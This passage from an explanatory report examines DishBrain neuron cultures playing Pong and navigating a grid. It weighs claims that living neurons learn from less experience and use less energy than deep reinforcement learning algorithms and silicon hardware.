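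The team recorded cultures at rest as well as during play, so it is at least possible to look for replay, in which patterns from a game recur afterwards without stimulation. Kagan and colleagues used the rest recordings as a baseline for performance and activity, not to search for such patterns.

### Experiments since then

Razi's group has since studied how cultures reorganize during a game. For *Graph-Based Representation Learning of Neuronal Dynamics and Behavior*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2024) analysed 262 sessions of Pong and 175 of rest from 24 cultures. They divided each session into overlapping two-minute windows and drew a network for each one, linking recording sites whose activity rose and fell together. They trained an artificial neural network with a memory of earlier windows to place sites with similar roles close together.

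In the windows with the best play, the sites formed clusters that largely matched their roles in the game, which were sensing the ball, moving the paddle up, and moving it down. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the method scored 0.81, compared with 0.63 for the best of six other methods. The clusters were absent during poor play and at rest. Simpler measures of the whole network had shown no significant difference between the best and worst windows.

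This is useful evidence about a culture's activity during good play, but not about memory. The team merged all of a culture's play sessions into a single record before the analysis, marking a spike wherever any session had one, and did the same for rest. This discards the order of the sessions, so the method cannot show whether a pattern lasted from one to the next. Merging would also blur any replay. The absence of clusters at rest does not support replay, but it does not rule it out.

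The group's 2025 comparison of cultures with learning algorithms also covers 24 cultures and the same numbers of play and rest sessions, so it almost certainly uses the same recordings. In it, Khajehnejad and colleagues call long-term learning in cultures "an open question" and leave to future work whether the changes last and whether learning carries over to other tasks. The continual learning project needs both questions answered.

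*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by a team from Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, comes closer to testing retention, though only over minutes. The team connected 26 cultures to a simulated six-by-six grid, where each had to steer towards food using a signal that represented smell. Over more than 4,000 hours, the team tried 1,296 ways of encoding the task in electrical pulses and found 12 that consistently produced learning across several episodes.

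In one version, cultures played five 30-step episodes with two minutes of rest between episodes, and the food appeared in the same places each time. If scores built up from one episode to the next, some effect of the earlier episodes must have lasted through the breaks. Choosing 12 settings from so many favours lucky ones, so the team ran each shortlisted setting four times to guard against this. The experiment had only one navigation task, so it did not test whether learning a second task would interfere with the first.

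Zhou and colleagues also used different cultures, which they grew from human stem cells. They identified both cortical and hippocampal neurons in them, which fits the 2022 suggestion to try other cell types. Their mathematical model also allows a culture to change without any input, so researchers will have to distinguish that change from forgetting before making any claim about retention.

Other laboratories have trained cultures on different problems. The 2025 review *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* describes cultures that steered a simulated animal towards chosen areas and others that guided a robot. Another review, *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, reports that repeated training can improve a culture's ability to recognize patterns and tell them apart. Improvement over repeated training requires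 some memory between rounds, but that memory could be short, and the improvement does not show that an old skill survives learning a new one.

According to the survey *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), some teams are exploring ways to train organoids, three-dimensional pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Organoids are better suited to studying neurogenesis than DishBrain's flat cultures because they often contain dividing cells that become neurons.

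### What the grant produced

No known result shows a DishBrain culture learning a second task while retaining the first. The question still seems to be open within Razi's group. In a speaker biography for the CNS 2026 conference, one of his postdoctoral researchers, who also works part-time at Cortical Labs, describes "investigating the presence of lifelong learning without catastrophic forgetting" in DishBrain. The biography gives no findings and may be out of date, since the latest event it mentions is a 2024 workshop.

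It is unclear what the grant paid for. The 2024 graph analysis would fit the project's subject, but its public version leaves the acknowledgements blank, and no paper crediting the grant has been found. The program presumably requires final reports, since the Australian Research Council offers a guide to writing them, but no public report on Razi's project has been found. A three-year grant from the 2023 round could run into 2026, so the final report may not be due yet.

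## Are living neurons more efficient than silicon machine learning?

People who call living neurons efficient may mean that they learn from less experience or that they use less energy, and often imply that they also end up performing better. Neuron cultures improved more over about 70 rallies of Pong than three standard learning algorithms did, but the algorithms overtook them after far more practice. The energy claim rests mostly on figures for whole brains, and the hardware that keeps a culture alive uses far more power than the cells probably do.

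### Seventy rallies each

Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, compared DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning, which applies reward-based learning to artificial neural networks. They wanted to measure sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. They used 174 sessions with human cultures, 110 with mouse cultures, and three well-known algorithms:

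- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains one part of the network to choose actions and another to judge whether they turned out better than expected.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) works in a similar way to A2C but limits how far each update can change the network's behaviour.

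Each algorithm played 70 rallies in each run, about as many as a culture plays in a 20-minute session. The team ran each algorithm 150 times with different random starting weights and rescaled every run to 20 minutes to compare the first five minutes with the last fifteen.

It also tested three input formats. In the image format, the algorithm received a 40 × 40 pixel grid showing the changes between two frames. The paddle-and-ball format replaced the pixels with four coordinates. The ball-only format used two numbers, one for each direction, to imitate the signals the cultures received.

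Average rally length rose significantly in both kinds of culture and in none of the algorithms, whatever the format. Only the cultures significantly reduced how often they missed the first ball. Their lead in the last fifteen minutes depended on the measure, as these significant differences show:

| Measure | Image | Paddle and ball | Ball only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rally length | Both kinds of culture beat all three algorithms | Both beat all three | Both beat all three |
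| Missing the first ball | Human cultures beat PPO | Human cultures beat DQN and A2C; mouse cultures beat DQN | Human cultures beat all three; mouse cultures beat DQN |
| Share of long rallies | Mouse cultures beat PPO | Mouse cultures beat PPO | Mouse cultures beat DQN; A2C beat human cultures |

The human cultures never significantly beat an algorithm on long rallies. The distribution of hits per minute did not differ significantly between the groups either. The human cultures had the largest relative gains, but they also started badly. In the first five minutes, they produced a smaller share of long rallies than every algorithm in both coordinate formats.

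The count of 70 rallies may also understate the cultures' experience. The sessions came from about two dozen cultures, so a typical culture played roughly a dozen times, while the algorithms started from scratch in every run. The count leaves out any earlier practice that the cultures retained. The 2022 results suggest that they retained nothing, in which case the count is fair but the skill they learned so quickly did not last from one session to the next.

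### What information the algorithms had

More seriously, two of the three formats seem to have left out information the algorithms needed. The cultures' electrodes signalled where the ball was relative to the paddle. In the ball-only format, as Khajehnejad and colleagues describe it, the algorithm received the ball's position on the court and nothing about the paddle. Without knowing where the paddle is, no learner can reliably tell whether to move it up or down.

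The paddle-and-ball format has a different flaw. Its input was the difference between two successive sets of coordinates, which showed how the ball and paddle had moved but not where they were. If both have just moved up by 1, the algorithm receives the same vertical changes whether the ball is at height 30 and the paddle at 10 or the reverse, although the paddle should move up in the first case and down in the second.

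The image format is fairer because a picture of the changes still shows where the ball is, and where the paddle is whenever it moves. But the network has to learn to interpret 1,600 pixels in 70 rallies. The team considered whether the size of the image had held the algorithms back, and took the algorithms' poor results with the smaller formats as evidence that it had not. Those results can't show whether image size mattered if the smaller formats lacked essential information. Adding two layers to the DQN network did not improve its overall performance with the coordinate formats, which is what one would expect if the problem was missing information.

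This means the experiment probably exaggerates the gap between the neurons and the algorithms. The algorithms might still have lost with better inputs, since 70 rallies is very little training for any of them.

### More practice and better software

The algorithms did learn when they had more practice. In the 2024 paper, all three reached a high level of performance after the team trained them for 11,000 episodes (one rally each) with the image format. That is about 157 times as much experience as 70 rallies, which take a culture 20 minutes. At that rate, a culture would need about 52 hours to play 11,000 rallies.

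A simulator can run much faster than that. It can also skip the eight seconds of random pulses and waiting after each miss, which alone would cut the 52 hours to about 28. A simulated game of Pong is very easy to repeat, so sample efficiency matters less there than it does for a robot that can break or a patient who has to be present.

The choice of algorithms also limits what the result shows about silicon. DQN dates from 2015 and PPO from 2017, and all three algorithms are model-free, meaning they learn which actions bring rewards without learning to predict what the game will do next. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods, which do learn to predict this, may need fewer samples, but they reply that model-free methods often do better in the long run and that many faster alternatives need more computing power. Those are reasonable points about final performance and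 computing power, but the paper's main claim is about samples, and the study did not test a model-based reinforcement learning method.

The team wrote and tested one other kind of software, an active inference agent based on the same theory that had inspired DishBrain's training. The agent performed as well as the human cell cultures, and in some cases better, when it remembered its last seven moves, but not when it remembered only three. This result weakens a broad claim that living neurons are more efficient than machine learning.

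The agent's designers helped it by supplying a ready-made map of the game with 37 × 8 × 8 = 2,368 possible states, including the positions of both the ball and the paddle. But it ran on an ordinary computer, so learning Pong in about 70 rallies does not require living neurons.

### The 2025 revision

Khajehnejad and colleagues published a revised version of the comparison in *Cyborg and Bionic Systems* in August 2025, keeping the three algorithms, the input formats and the main result. They tested more learning rates, which made no significant difference, and extended the long training run to tens of thousands of episodes. This time they marked the cultures' final scores on the graphs, and all three algorithms eventually beat them on rally length, first-ball misses and long rallies. The claim that cultures perform better in the end is therefore false for this game, at least for cultures with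 20 minutes of practice.

The main addition is an analysis of how the cultures' activity changed within each session. The team mapped links between recording sites, as in the 2024 graph analysis, but compared the first two minutes with the last two. During play, the links became stronger on average and separate clusters became more connected. Neither changed significantly at rest.

This fits the idea that cultures reorganize quickly as they learn, but stimulation alone might explain the change, as it might in the 2022 experiment. The rest sessions were also half as long as the game sessions. The paper gives the number of game sessions as 248, 262, 284 or 285 in different places without fully explaining the differences, which makes the analysis harder to check.

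The revised paper ends by describing the cultures as a path to fast learning "unachievable by current silicon-based approaches alone". The active inference agent, which the team kept in the supplement, is evidence against that. Several of the researchers also had a commercial interest in the result. According to the 2024 disclosure, three of the five authors had worked for Cortical Labs, and one of them, Kagan, owned shares in the company.

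### A second task

The 2026 navigation experiment by Cortical Labs and Honda's research institute also included a DQN. Zhou and colleagues found that, with equal practice, cultures using the best settings scored 1.18 times as high as the DQN in one long episode and 1.25 times as high over five short ones. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match them. With up to 1,000 episodes, it levelled off at about 75% of the maximum score. The cultures still seemed to be improving when their five episodes ended, so the highest score they could reach is unknown.

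This is useful support for the sample-efficiency claim because it comes from a different task and different equipment. The team also searched about 9,500 DQN settings, so the comparison was not simply with a badly tuned DQN.

But the DQN had to learn from each experience once and then discard it, to match the cultures' conditions. A standard DQN stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly, which is one of the main ways it learns more from limited practice. The task was also so small, with three possible signals and three possible actions, that a simple program could store everything it needed in a table of nine numbers. Zhou and colleagues left out such methods, considering them too simple to capture how biological and artificial networks learn. That is a fair reason in a study of learning, but a test of whether cells outperform silicon needs to include them.

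The experiment also weakens the earlier comparison's argument that cultures arguably don't need the fine-tuning that algorithms do. With the best 1% of settings, the cultures chose the correct action 39% of the time in the first episode and 53% in the fifth, where chance is 33%. With the worst 1%, the rate fell from 21% to 16%. Finding the good settings took a long search, which a count of five episodes leaves out.

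### How much energy the cells use

Razi's comparison of the brain with a lightbulb is about right for a whole brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts and has about 86 billion neurons. Dividing the power equally among them gives a rough figure for a DishBrain culture:

20 W ÷ 86,000,000,000 ≈ 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron

0.23 billionths of a watt × 800,000 neurons ≈ 0.0002 W, or 0.2 milliwatts

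At that rate, the cells would use about a quarter of a joule in a 20-minute game. This is only an estimate, because neurons in a dish have different connections and activity than neurons in a brain, and brains also use energy on cells other than neurons.

The figure also leaves out everything else the culture needs. Khajehnejad and colleagues kept theirs in an incubator at 36°C with controlled oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity, and replaced half of the nutrient fluid every two days. The electrodes, the amplifiers and the computer that runs the game, detects the spikes and generates the pulses also need power. The 20 watts for a brain also exclude the body that keeps it warm, feeds it and removes its waste.

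The team did not measure energy use in either version of the Pong comparison. It said energy use was difficult to compare directly but still asserted that biological systems use orders of magnitude less. The algorithms ran on a quad-core Intel Core i5, a type of personal computer processor that typically draws tens of watts.

Comparisons with supercomputers are even less informative. The survey *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* compares the brain's 20 watts with the 29.6 megawatts used by El Capitan, the most powerful supercomputer in February 2026, and estimates that the two have roughly similar computing power. The estimate for the brain converts its activity into arithmetic operations that neurons don't perform. It also provides little information about the efficiency of cells in a dish, which play Pong badly.

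### The CL1 and the Singapore rack

Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a machine that houses a culture, keeps it alive and connects it to software. The best figures for its power use come from Zhou and colleagues, many of whom work for the company. They took 96,186 readings from 67 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts. The middle 98% of readings fell between 10.6 and 25.5 watts.

The company made these measurements itself, but they are detailed and plausible. They cover the machine in use, not the 60 days that the cultures spent maturing beforehand or the production of their nutrient fluid. By the estimate above, the roughly 200,000 neurons that the team put on a chip in its mixed cultures use about 0.05 milliwatts. The machine therefore uses nearly half a million times as much power as the cells.

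At that density, matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 430,000 CL1s, which would draw almost 10 megawatts. This is not a forecast, because future machines could spread the overhead across many more cells. But it shows that the lightbulb figure for brains doesn't automatically apply to biological computers.

Zhou and colleagues contrast the CL1 with a workstation containing graphics processors, which uses about 600 watts. But the DQN in their experiment had a hidden layer of only eight units, so it needs no graphics processor. Once trained, it could run on a cheap microcontroller drawing well under a watt. On the one task where the team compared cells with silicon, silicon could probably use less power. The team acknowledges that fair energy benchmarks don't exist yet, because nobody knows how to measure a culture's computing capacity.

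In August 2026, a rack of 20 CL1s began operating in Singapore. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's figure of about 25 watts per unit, which is close to the measured figure. At that rate, the rack would draw about 500 watts, slightly less than the workstation. NUS Medicine, the medical school that hosts the rack, calls it a "biological data center prototype".

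Reports disagree about how many cells the rack contains. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million neurons, or 800,000 per unit. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 4 million, or 200,000 per unit, which is more consistent with the numbers Zhou and colleagues used. Nexithon also reports that Cortical Labs has 120 more units in Melbourne and that the energy claim still has no published benchmark.

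A useful benchmark would compare the total energy that cells and chips use to do the same task equally well. That total should include upkeep, because a culture has to be kept alive between tasks. At 22.7 watts, keeping one alive for six months takes about 100 kilowatt-hours, whether or not it does any work.

### Obstacles to replacing silicon

Even if cells learned from less experience and used less energy, researchers would still have to solve several practical problems before cells could become the "viable replacement" for silicon that Razi hopes for.

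The cells die, and anything they have learned is lost with them. Nexithon Technologies reports that the CL1 keeps them alive for six months. Anyone can save an artificial network's weights as a file and load them onto many chips, but there is no comparable way to read all the connections in a culture and reproduce them in another, so each new culture would need its own training. In the Pong experiments, the researchers couldn't even see the physical connections properly because the chips were opaque.

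Cultures also differ from one another. Khajehnejad and colleagues found that neurons attached in different places and that different groups became active, which blurred the results when they averaged over whole regions of the chip. Because of this variation, Zhou and colleagues tested each setting on several cultures at once. Their best settings also produced learning in cultures they had not used in the search. A manufacturer might therefore be able to standardize the training, even if the trained cultures still differed.

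Getting information in and out of neuron cultures is slow. The chips in the navigation experiment had 60 electrodes, or one for every 3,300 or so neurons in the mixed cultures. With the best settings, each move took two to four seconds, followed by feedback that lasted twice as long. The culture therefore received one of three signals about its surroundings every six to twelve seconds, which carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The researchers deliberately chose a simple task, and DishBrain's chips can read from many more sites, but processing text or video would require an enormous increase in the rate of information transfer.

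Larger cultures are also hard to feed. In *Starting a Synthetic Biological Intelligence Lab from Scratch*, Tanveer, Patel and colleagues (2024) explain that nutrients diffuse only about 300 micrometres into tissue without blood vessels, and that deeper cells die. Flat cultures avoid this problem but can only grow outwards. Growing working blood vessels in a dish is difficult, and every culture has to stay sterile.

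Engineers may be able to copy some of the brain's efficiency without its cells. Zhu, Schaffer and Yang (2026) explain in *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* that conventional computers spend much of their energy moving data between memory and processor, whereas neurons and their connections store information where they process it. Neuromorphic chips imitate this arrangement in electronics, and many work only when a signal arrives. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), including Kagan, acknowledge in their review *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that this hardware currently outperforms living cells in scalability and robustness. Biological computers would have to beat these chips as well as conventional ones.
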